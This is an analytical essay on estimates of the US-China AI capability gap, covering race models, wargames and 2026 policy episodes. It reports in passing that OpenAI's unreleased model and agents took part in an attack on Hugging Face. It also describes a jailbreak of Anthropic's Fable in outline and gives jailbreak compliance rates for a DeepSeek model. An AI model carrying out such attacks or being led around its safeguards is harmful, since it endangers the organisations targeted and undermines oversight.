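Uneven publicity can distort that comparison too. American launch failures helped create the belief in a missile gap because everyone could see them, while Soviet problems stayed hidden. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the news quickly became public, but news of the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 came from an unnamed source. Americans who hear about most of their own side's setbacks and few of China's will tend to overestimate China.

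### Which lessons survive?

The most useful lesson for AI is to separate what a rival could build from what it has decided to build. In 1957 analysts turned an estimate of Soviet capacity into a forecast by assuming that Soviet leaders would use all of it. An analyst who counts China's chips should also say what the government or a company would have to decide in order to produce a given model with them, and look for signs of that decision.

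Analysts who report no sign of a secret Chinese model should also say how much they have searched. US intelligence agencies could do this once they had photographs from the Corona satellites, but nobody has anything like that coverage for a small, specialised AI model.

Given this uncertainty, it is safer to give a most likely figure and a separate worst case than to lean every estimate towards the worst case. The agencies overestimated Soviet bombers and early ICBMs, but underestimated the first Soviet atomic bomb, the biological weapons programme and the ICBM force of the late 1960s. Always adding a margin for hidden Soviet strength would have improved the underestimates but made the overestimates worse. Giving two separate figures lets planners prepare for the worst without believing it is probable.

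Recording dissent helped, because the Army's footnotes preserved a better argument than the main text. But the Air Force's footnotes were just as prominent and much further from the truth. Readers need a way to tell which dissenters to trust, and past accuracy is the most obvious one. The agencies sometimes checked their own work. CIA's *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (1957), for example, reviewed their early missile estimates. Organisations that estimate the US-China AI gap could do the same by publishing dated forecasts and scoring them when new models come out.

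An estimate also depends on who makes it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a government-run AGI project should have a special division to track adversaries' progress. The project would need this information, but the division would be tempted, as the Air Force was, to overstate a rival's progress, because a close rival is a good argument for more money and fewer delays. Another agency with no stake in the project's budget should make its own estimate from the same evidence. The CIA's record on Soviet missiles suggests that this would remove only some of the error.

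## How does uncertainty about a rival change the risk of a race?

Better information about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. During the missile gap scare, an accurate count of Soviet launchers would have given Washington less reason to hurry. But a developer that learns its rival is very close may cut safety work to stay ahead. Researchers have built mathematical models that help to show which features of a race determine whether openness makes it safer, though the models can't predict how likely an AI disaster is.

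### The basic model

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues extended this model with a two-state version in which luck affects who wins. Each state has a research capability x, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. The state then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner uses the technology, which goes well with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

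A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Enmity, η, measures how much a rival's safe win hurts the state. At η = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the state as a disaster.

A state's chance of winning depends on the difference in performance:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (own performance − rival's performance)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that CAISI uses for a model's chance of solving a task. The number m is the race's decisiveness. When m is near zero, the race is close to a coin toss, and when m is very large, the better performer almost always wins.

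One unit of capability equals the performance a state gains by giving up safety completely. A reckless state can always make up for a lack of skill if μ is 1, but often can't if μ is 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the "no information" case, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In the "private" case, each state knows only its own. In the "public" case, each state knows both. In all three cases, both states know the values of μ, η and m.

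### When the better performer always wins

The formulas are simplest when m is extremely large. Suppose both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The leader can afford to raise its safety until the follower is indifferent between the two, which gives:

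leader's safety = Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1

When capabilities are private, a state can't respond to its rival's actual position. It weighs the extra chance of winning against the extra risk of disaster if it wins. A capable state will probably win anyway, so it has less to gain from cutting safety. The result is:

safety = x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1

When neither state knows its own capability, both choose the same safety level, μ/(2η), again up to 1.

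Averaging over all the capabilities that the two states could have gives the overall risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.9, it is:

| Range of capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 7.5% | 21% |

Openness is slightly safer than secrecy when μ is 1, but almost three times as dangerous when μ is 4. Two pairs of states from the μ = 4 case show why:

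| Capabilities of the two states | Risk if private | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 and 3.4 (strong and close) | 0% | 78% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 (weak and far apart) | 37% | 0% |

The state at 3.6 would beat 90% of possible rivals without cutting any safety, so it cuts none when it doesn't know its rival's capability. If it learns that its rival is at 3.4, it drops its safety to 0.22 to stay ahead. The state at 1.2 cuts safety when it doesn't know its rival's capability, because it fears that its rival is stronger. Once it learns that its rival is far behind, it can keep full safety.

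The average risk depends on how common dangerous pairs of states are. With public information, a race is dangerous when the two states' capabilities are within 0.9 of each other. With private information, it is dangerous when both capabilities are below 1.9. At μ = 4, about 40% of pairs meet the first condition, but only 23% meet the second. At μ = 1, almost every pair meets both, so the two risks are nearly the same.

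The article by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives a formula for when public information becomes riskier than the alternative: μ must exceed ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η), which is 2.84 when enmity (η) is 0.9. This threshold must be wrong, because the article's own formulas for safety put the crossover at about 1.44. At μ = 2, which is below the printed threshold, the risk is already 38% with public information, compared with 30% without it.

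The cube is probably a misprint for a square, although the squared version gives 1.64 here and is exact only when enmity is below about 0.62. The cube also appears in the August 2023 draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues. But they ran their main simulation at μ = 1.44, and a label on the draft's graph marks private and public safety as equal in the Armstrong model, so they seem to have had the right value. The error doesn't affect their main conclusions.

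The table also shows the least risk when no developer knows any model's capability, including its own, and Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this no-information case is never riskier than the private one. This is a poor argument for ignorance, because a developer that doesn't know what its own model can do also doesn't know which precautions the model needs. The formulas leave out this connection because they treat knowledge of capability and work on safety as separate.

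### Putting the measured gap into the model

In the formula for the public case, a lead matters only relative to the delay that safety would cause. If full safety would delay the leader by T months, the leader can accept that delay when its lead is at least η × T months, where η is enmity. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of six and a half months would allow about seven months of safety work.

If full safety would take a year, a leader with a lead of six and a half months would choose a safety level of 0.60. If it believed its lead was only four months, it would choose 0.37. Underestimating its lead by two and a half months would therefore raise the risk of disaster from 40% to 63%, even though the rival's actual progress was the same.

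These percentages are only illustrations, because the formulas assume that a developer with no safety is certain to cause a disaster, and nobody knows how long full safety would take to achieve. But the example shows that an estimate of the gap is of limited use without an estimate of how long the safety work takes. The relevant lead is also the future lead between internal models, which is harder to measure than the current gap between public ones.

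### When luck matters

Luck plays some part in most races, but it matters less as m, the decisiveness of the race, rises. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. Cutting safety to gain a small lead therefore raises the chance of winning much more in a decisive race.

Two equally capable states that know they are equal will choose a safety level of 2/(η × m), capped at 1, where η is enmity. When η is 0.9, they keep full safety as long as m is below about 2.2. Their safety level falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and to 0.22 at m = 10.

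Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44. Private information was riskier when decisiveness (m) was below 6, and public information was riskier above that. Close rivals explain much of this switch. A small gain in performance shifts the odds of winning most when the two sides are level, so states that know they are level respond strongly to any change in decisiveness. States that don't know their rival's position respond less, so their safety recovers more slowly as luck becomes more important.

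The authors conclude that openness is safer early in a technology's development, when luck matters more, and secrecy is safer near the end. They illustrate the declining role of luck with the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials had a much clearer idea of what building a bomb would require, and the United States greatly increased its spending.

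This advice is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured m. So far, small leads in released models have not decided the race, which suggests low decisiveness (a low m). But if one side came to believe that the next model could automate AI research and put it permanently ahead, it would act as if m were high, whether or not it was right. The crossover at 6 also depends on the choice of μ and η. At μ = 1, for example, public information is slightly safer even when the better performer always wins.

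### Enmity and shared accidents

Enmity can matter more than information. With μ at 1 and the better performer certain to win, cutting enmity from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers the risk from 63% to 27% under public information and from 65% to 49% under private information. Public information is much safer at the lower enmity because a follower that can tolerate its rival's victory has little reason to overtake it recklessly.

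In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety matters, since both sides may test dangerous systems along the way. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it is less cautious. In the no-information case with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.9, giving both sides' safety equal weight raises the risk of disaster from 44% to 69%. This version fits AI better, because American and Chinese developers both release models long before either side could be said to have won.

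Whether a large gap calms both sides also depends on how hostile they are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when states use a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap is more dangerous when hostility is high. A desperate follower may use the technology despite its risks, so proof of a big American lead would not necessarily make China more careful.

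### When rivals can respond to each other

In the models so far, each side chooses its safety level once. Real developers can slow down, watch what their rival does and speed up again. Each side can then also use information to check whether the other is holding back.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, below the companies' top speed of 1. There is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, but only while the more capable company is above the level that safety knowledge can handle. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

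A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The authors summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, which is the constant level of risk that would make racing equally attractive. The outcome depends on where this hazard lies:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing whatever the other did.
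- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both mutual racing and mutual restraint are stable. Each company races if it expects the other to race.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not, because a leader would gain by pausing even against a rival that never did.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. A moderate danger can therefore be worse than a severe one, because it may not be enough to make the companies stop.

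Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A company that breaks the safe pace can race undetected during this lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing, the cheater has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, and it keeps that lead. If g is 0.5, a lag of 15 weeks allows a lead worth about seven weeks of full-speed progress. Fifteen weeks is roughly how long the public waited for a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview.

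If the lag is too long, cheating pays and restraint breaks down. With the same values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk above the safe level, the paper's formula gives the longest lag at which restraint can survive:

| Risk of disaster | Longest lag that allows restraint |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | any lag |

The lag is measured in the time a racing company needs to gain one unit of capability. These units are not calibrated to any real company, so they can't be used to judge whether six weeks of secrecy is too long. In the model, though, the tolerable lag grows about tenfold as the risk rises from 0.6 to 0.95. Faster disclosure helps most when the danger is real but not overwhelming. Even then, it makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing remains stable at every lag.

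Secrecy is more dangerous than the formula suggests, because the formula treats hidden models as harmless until deployment. The unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did damage while OpenAI was still testing it. An internal model can also speed up its owner's research.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a harsher case, in which a company that stops can't start again. If each company's view of the other is very noisy, the rival learns of a stop too late to follow. The companies can then end up in a race that neither ever leaves, which makes disaster certain. This can't happen if each company can observe the other perfectly and knows that the other is rational.

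Trust matters separately from monitoring. If the companies have little confidence in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate confidence, they might stop immediately or race forever. When confidence is high, halving the probability that a rival is irrational cuts the chance of an endless race between two rational companies to roughly a quarter. Accurately measuring Chinese models would therefore do little to reassure an American official who thinks China's leaders will race whatever happens.

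These results are compatible with the finding that openness can be dangerous, because the models are about different kinds of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues ask what happens when a state learns how capable its rival is before making a single choice. Fudenberg and Koh ask how quickly a company can see what its rival is doing and respond. In their model with hidden progress, both companies know they start level, so openness can't alarm them by revealing that the race is close. Openness can cause panic if it shows that a rival is close, but it can also make it safe to slow down if it shows that the rival has done so. In practice, the same test result may reveal both how close a rival is and whether it has slowed down.

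### When a disaster is worse than losing

In the basic model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a rival at maximum enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and make it safe. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be far greater than 1.

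In a simplified model, two equal states want a prize that only one can have, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If winning is worth 1 and both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone gets 0.85 minus 15% of the loss from a catastrophe, so racing alone is worse than both pausing once that loss exceeds about 2.3 times the value of winning. Even then, a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing, because if it paused it would lose and still be exposed to the catastrophe. Above that level of harm, the states need to trust each other to pause more than they need to know who is ahead.

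In the full model, Roussel and colleagues find that a moderate increase in uncertainty about the technology makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions. When states are less sure that a sprint would bring victory, they have less reason to risk one. This resembles the finding that less decisive races are safer, but the two models share much of their logic, so one result does not independently confirm the other.

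The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The strength of the argument still depends on its assumptions. The 15% figure matters a great deal, because at 5% the harm from a catastrophe in the simplified example would have to be more than nine times the value of winning before racing alone stopped being worthwhile.

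### Do the assumptions fit the United States and China?

Most of the models have two players, each acting as a single unit, but the American side consists of several competing companies. News that China was further behind than expected might reassure the White House but not Anthropic, whose nearest rivals in late 2026 were American. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can add to the danger, so a model of two states may miss much of the pressure to race.

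It is also doubtful that AI is a race for a single prize. Developers earn money from each generation of models, and a country that comes second can still use AI in its factories and hospitals. If Chan and other specialists are right that Beijing mainly wants widespread use of AI, Beijing's enmity in the technical sense is fairly low. People who expect the first AGI to give its owner lasting dominance would put enmity close to 1, and would choose less safety than Chan would on the same evidence about capabilities.

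Each state in the basic model knows the true range of its rival's possible capabilities. Analysts of Chinese AI don't have this knowledge, and a mistaken belief can make a race riskier. Suppose both states wrongly come to believe that the average capability of possible rivals is three-quarters of the maximum instead of half. In a decisive race with private information and enmity at 0.9, a state with a capability of 1.2 would cut its safety from 0.63 to 0.32. The risk if it won would rise from 37% to 68%, even though neither state had become more capable.

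Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s as a case in which private information was dangerous. It fits this kind of mistake better than it fits their model, because the American estimates were wrong and not just uncertain. Their space race example fits the model better. The launch of Sputnik was public, the Soviet lead was small, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons are an odd example of a small gap kept private, since the superpowers were far ahead. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't also test it.

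The models also leave out deliberate deception, but their formulas imply that a close follower has a strong reason to look weak. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2, the follower's is 1.0, and enmity is 0.9. If the leader knows this, it drops its safety to 0.22 and wins, and the follower's expected payoff is only 0.02. If the follower can make its capability look like 0.2, the leader chooses full safety. The follower can then overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, for a payoff of almost 0.8.

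A weak follower has no such reason to look strong. If its real capability were 0.2 and it convinced the leader that it was at 1.0, it would still lose, and the leader's panic would expose both to a 78% risk of disaster. Khrushchev boasted anyway because he wanted prestige and diplomatic concessions, which these formulas leave out. Chinese companies that exaggerate their progress may likewise be thinking of customers and investors. A developer's claims therefore need independent testing, whether they suggest its capability is high or low.

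### The Intelligence Rising games

People playing a game can lie, steal, misjudge one another and change their minds, which the models mostly rule out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. In each turn, the teams choose their policies and divide up their research effort without knowing the others' choices. They can keep some of these choices secret after the turn ends.

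Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Company teams often stressed safety to governments but gave it a low priority internally. When teams agreed to slow down, deception was common and trust was hard to establish. Some races ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. None of the formulas above include this outcome. The possibility of an attack changes the value of information, because clear proof that a rival is about to win could provoke one.

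The games are weak evidence about how real governments would behave. The paper is based on the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game, decided what happened when players acted, and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most sessions included people who worked on AI or were training to do so, and the conference sessions all took place at events of the Effective Altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. None of the in-person sessions took place in China, so the behaviour of the Chinese teams may reflect Western players' expectations of Beijing more than how Beijing would act.

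## How have estimates of the gap shaped decisions?

American officials have had to make decisions about AI without agreeing on how far ahead of China their country is. Several have estimated the lead in months, usually while arguing for or against a policy, but few have explained how they reached their estimates.

### What officials said about the lead

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI and crypto "czar", said in 2025 that the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead" in AI models, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. He thought the lead was longer in hardware, with Nvidia about two years ahead of Huawei and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC several years ahead of its Chinese equivalent.

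Sacks did not name a test that supported his estimate of the gap in models. The estimate is consistent with one comparison, in which DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

By June 2026 Sacks had left the job and put the lead at six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. His figure was close to the best public measurement, CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, published five weeks earlier. The change from his 2025 estimate is weak evidence that the lead had grown, because both estimates mostly fall within the range of four to fourteen months that Epoch AI has found since 2023.

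| Date | Speaker | Claim | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Sacks | Three to six months ahead in models | No test named |
| May 2026 | Sacks | Chinese models will have advanced hacking ability within about six months | A forecast, with "advanced" left undefined |
| 8 June 2026 | Sacks | Six to nine months ahead | Close to CAISI's estimate for one Chinese model |
| June 2026 | Trump | Beating China "by a lot" | No measure given |
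| 22 June 2026 | Five Eyes cyber agencies | "Not years, it is months" | Time until AI transforms hacking, not a gap between countries |
| September 2026 | Trump | Leading "China, and all others" | No measure given |

Trump made the June remark in an interview with Axios. Without a unit or a test, no evidence could prove it wrong.

NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) doesn't mention China, though people often cite it as evidence about the country. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. In the statement, six heads of cyber security agencies warned that frontier models would exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence within months. Most of the text advises company boards on steps such as installing security updates faster and replacing old systems.

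CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected hacking abilities like Fable 5's to be broadly available to the public within the year. Axios reported, citing officials, that the rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency, and that both countries had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated. The officials may well have been right about the agencies' thinking, but "months" was not an official estimate of the American lead.

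### The same estimate, opposite policies

In May and June 2026, people cited an American lead of a few months to support three different policies. Sacks argued that heavy regulation could make America lose its lead. Security experts wanted the government to let Anthropic release its best models. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips and on access to American models.

People have also drawn different conclusions from a large lead. Anthropic has argued that it would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI, while Trump has treated America's lead as a reason to keep going.

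These arguments differ because each adds a claim that the estimate of the gap can't support by itself. Sacks has to assume that regulation would cause enough delay to matter. If the government held every new model for six weeks before release while the developer kept training the next one, every release would come six weeks late, so a lead of seven and a half months would fall to about six and stay there. But if each review also stopped work on the next model, the lead would shrink by another six weeks each time. With two reviews a year, and no change in China's pace, it would be gone in less than three years. Sacks's argument is therefore much stronger against rules that stop training than against rules that delay release.

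Anthropic's argument for tighter controls depends on the assumption that Chinese developers stay close mainly by using American chips and copying American models. If their progress comes mostly from their own research, tighter controls would delay them less.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States, even Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

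The government did not publish its letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the warning came from Amazon.

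Officials' accounts focused on Anthropic's conduct. Sacks said that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and had refused to fix it. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

In the one account that mentions China, Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, a person familiar with the matter said the White House had imposed the limits partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, pointed out that this claim rested on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

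Even if the source was right, no public account says that officials consulted an estimate of the gap. They did have to assume that a gap existed, since keeping Mythos from China makes sense only if Mythos can do something Chinese models can't. Later tests supported that assumption for hacking, where even Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models.

The order was a poor way to protect such a lead. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody objected that the government had left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 untouched, although it too had completed the British institute's simulated network attack. But GPT-5.5 succeeded in only one of ten attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded more often, so the two models were not equals. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, former White House official Chris McGuire objected that Canadians could not use the American models, while loopholes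 let the chips used to make such models reach China.

Critics of the order used the gap to argue against it. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* describes an open letter, organised by Alex Stamos, whose signatories called Chinese open-weight models "only months behind" the best American ones. They reasoned that if attackers would soon have similar tools, defenders needed the American models at once. British tests published the following month supported the claim about open models. The signatories also said that the Chinese government probably had better private models, but they gave no evidence for this.

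Investors warned that the export freeze was giving Chinese rivals time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. The freeze lasted less than three weeks, about a tenth of an estimated gap of six to seven months. The delay to research was probably shorter still, since Anthropic's American staff could keep working with the models.

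The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the department had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable and "strengthen America's leadership in AI". But Anthropic had also agreed to extra safeguards, and a US official told Axios that the controls had succeeded in making the company work with the administration. Anthropic's cooperation explains the timing better than any new information about China. In this case officials and critics used the gap mainly to defend positions they had reached for other reasons, although complaints about Chinese competition may have shortened the freeze.

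### Washington's response to Kimi K3

The release of Kimi K3 in July gave Washington a much more direct reason to think about the gap. Axios wrote at the time that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" and that many in Washington were surprised. In late 2022, some experts had put the lead at three years or more.

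K3's scores depended heavily on the choice of test, and a gap of "weeks" was the most alarming reading of them. Officials still had to respond to it. According to Chow, they had to decide how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get more of the world to use American technology.

Estimates of the gap had very little effect on decisions at first. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the government was "taking a very close look" at how China was spreading its AI. Duncan reports in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that the White House did not answer questions about its plans. Waiting was defensible while testers disagreed so much. Restricting Chinese models would also have protected American companies at home without helping them keep customers abroad.

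Washington did act later in the year. In September three security agencies accused Chinese developers of illicit distillation, and in November the Commerce Department restricted the rental of chips in overseas data centres. K3 may have made both steps easier, but it did not start the campaign for either. Anthropic notes that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the rental loophole in January 2026, six months before K3 appeared.

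Sacks's reaction is the clearest case of someone using an estimate to justify a view he already held. When K3 seemed to have almost caught up, he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres, state rules and proposed federal agencies, and that this was how to lose the race. CAISI then published tests in which K3 was far behind at hacking. Marcus writes in *An open letter to David Sacks* that Sacks used those results, too, to argue for light regulation and American primacy.

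Marcus accepted that the gap was closing but denied that American regulation was the reason. The dates support him on the June controls. Moonshot must have done most of its work on K3 before the controls began, and Fable 5 was back on sale when K3 came out. The dates don't show whether state laws or limits on data centres could slow American developers in future.

The July attack on Hugging Face, which turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents, suggested that availability is another measure of the lead. Hugging Face said it turned to a Chinese model after the safeguards on commercial AI tools blocked it from using them to defend itself. The Chinese model was probably weaker than the best American ones, but it was more useful that day because it was available. Duncan described the episode as a cautionary tale for people worried about America's lead.

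### The September dispute over slowing down

In September Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down, seeking "an extra year or two". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these regardless of what others did.

The measured gap was too small for American companies to provide that much time alone without giving up the lead. If they had stopped for a year while Chinese developers continued at their usual speed, China would have caught up after about six or seven months. Even on the 11-month forward-looking projection from July, it would have caught up before the year ended. A slowdown could shrink the lead less if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying, because they would have fewer new American models to copy.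 Amodei's third step, international cooperation, was therefore essential to the plan.

Trump refused to slow down AI development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his claim from a New York Times report of 14 September: "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." According to the same report, he thought a smart president was enough to rein in AI.

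A comfortable lead would normally make a pause less risky, so Trump's claim could have supported Amodei's case. It counted against a pause only when combined with his belief that whoever wins AI wins everything. In the race models, this belief corresponds to high enmity and a decisive race.

Trump's view of the lead probably didn't drive the decision. His administration had been promising to remove regulatory barriers since 2025, when Sacks thought the lead was only three to six months, and it kept that position when Trump thought the lead was large. It had intervened in June because of a specific security fear, although the estimated gap hadn't changed. The gap seems to have limited what Amodei could propose more than it motivated his proposal.

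### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic gave its view of the gap in its May 2026 essay, *2028*. The essay describes two possible versions of 2028, the year the company expects AI to transform the economy and the balance of power.

In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. If an American company releases a model in 2028 that is as big an advance as Mythos Preview was, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for something similar. Democracies use the time to set the rules, and most of the world uses American AI.

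In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys them faster in its economy and armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba use their data centres to sell cheap, good-enough AI across much of the developing world.

Anthropic argues that policy will decide which country leads. It says American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones in May 2026, though it calls such estimates "necessarily uncertain". It thinks that stopping chip smuggling, overseas chip rental and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

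The essay's compute figures support the lower half of that range better than the upper half. It cites a study that found tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The formula used earlier, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year, converts that advantage into a lead of 11 months. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of about 170 times. According to the essay, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those ratios would imply a lead of 15 to 18 months if Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips and American ones only Nvidia's, but controls would have to be almost watertight to achieve that.

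Anthropic also claims that a close race is bad for safety because companies will release models sooner and governments will hesitate to regulate. It says Chinese developers take fewer precautions. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety results by 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American models.

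The race models partly support this argument, but Anthropic's nearest rivals are American. Unless American companies also agree to give up some of the US lead for the sake of safety, competition among them could use it up.

Rendall and colleagues make a more basic objection to racing. They argue that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence, and that an American sprint could persuade it to try. They also warn that states may start wars when they fear a shift in the balance of power. Anthropic, however, expects an "overwhelming" American advantage to deter aggression. Either could be right, depending on whether Beijing would see the advantage as permanent and threatening. Its essay doesn't examine how China might react while the American lead is growing but not yet secure.

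Marcus would rather see the United States work with China on AI for the common good than enter a new cold war. Anthropic supports talks on safety but says they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. The two governments agreed to start a dialogue in September, when the gap was well under 12 months, so a large lead isn't necessary to begin talks, though one might help the United States get better terms.

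Others think controls backfire. Axios wrote that every move to protect the American lead gives rivals another reason to work around it, and gave the example of Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Sakana's Fugu Ultra switches between publicly available models, and the company promises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Cody thinks limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China but that controls on models will fail, because only a few companies make chips, while a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. If he is right, the half of Anthropic's plan about chips is more likely to work than the half about access to models.

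### Who gains from high and low estimates?

Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends, because they would weaken competitors that sell similar services for less. Its essay presents the gap as small enough to worry about and easy to widen if Washington acts, which is the description that best supports those policies.

Anthropic's emphasis also changed between May and June. In May it called Mythos Preview a wake-up call and warned of what China could have done if it had had such a model first. In June, while fighting the government's order, it said that other public models had the abilities shown in the Fable jailbreak. The two statements are compatible, because the jailbreak exposed only a small part of what Mythos could do, but each suited what Anthropic was asking for at the time.

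Chip sellers, by contrast, benefit when Huawei looks strong, because there then seems to be less point in refusing to sell to its customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that America should make sure every AI developer in the world builds on American technology, which would include developers in China. Anthropic's low figures for Huawei make refusing to sell seem more worthwhile. Independent counts of Huawei's output would therefore be more useful than either company's opinion.

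Other technology companies have cited the threat from China to argue against regulation for years. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer. In August 2026 he was still calling for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in a passage Rendall and colleagues quote. Between the two statements, estimates of the US lead fell from years to months, but the conclusion hardly changed.

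Defence officials and contractors have made similar arguments for a bigger military role. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Concern about China probably contributed, but the technology was also improving quickly, so the increase doesn't show that anyone inflated the threat.

News organisations can have a stake too. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published Chow's report that the lead had shrunk to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The article discloses the ownership, and American outlets also reported much the same about the lead.

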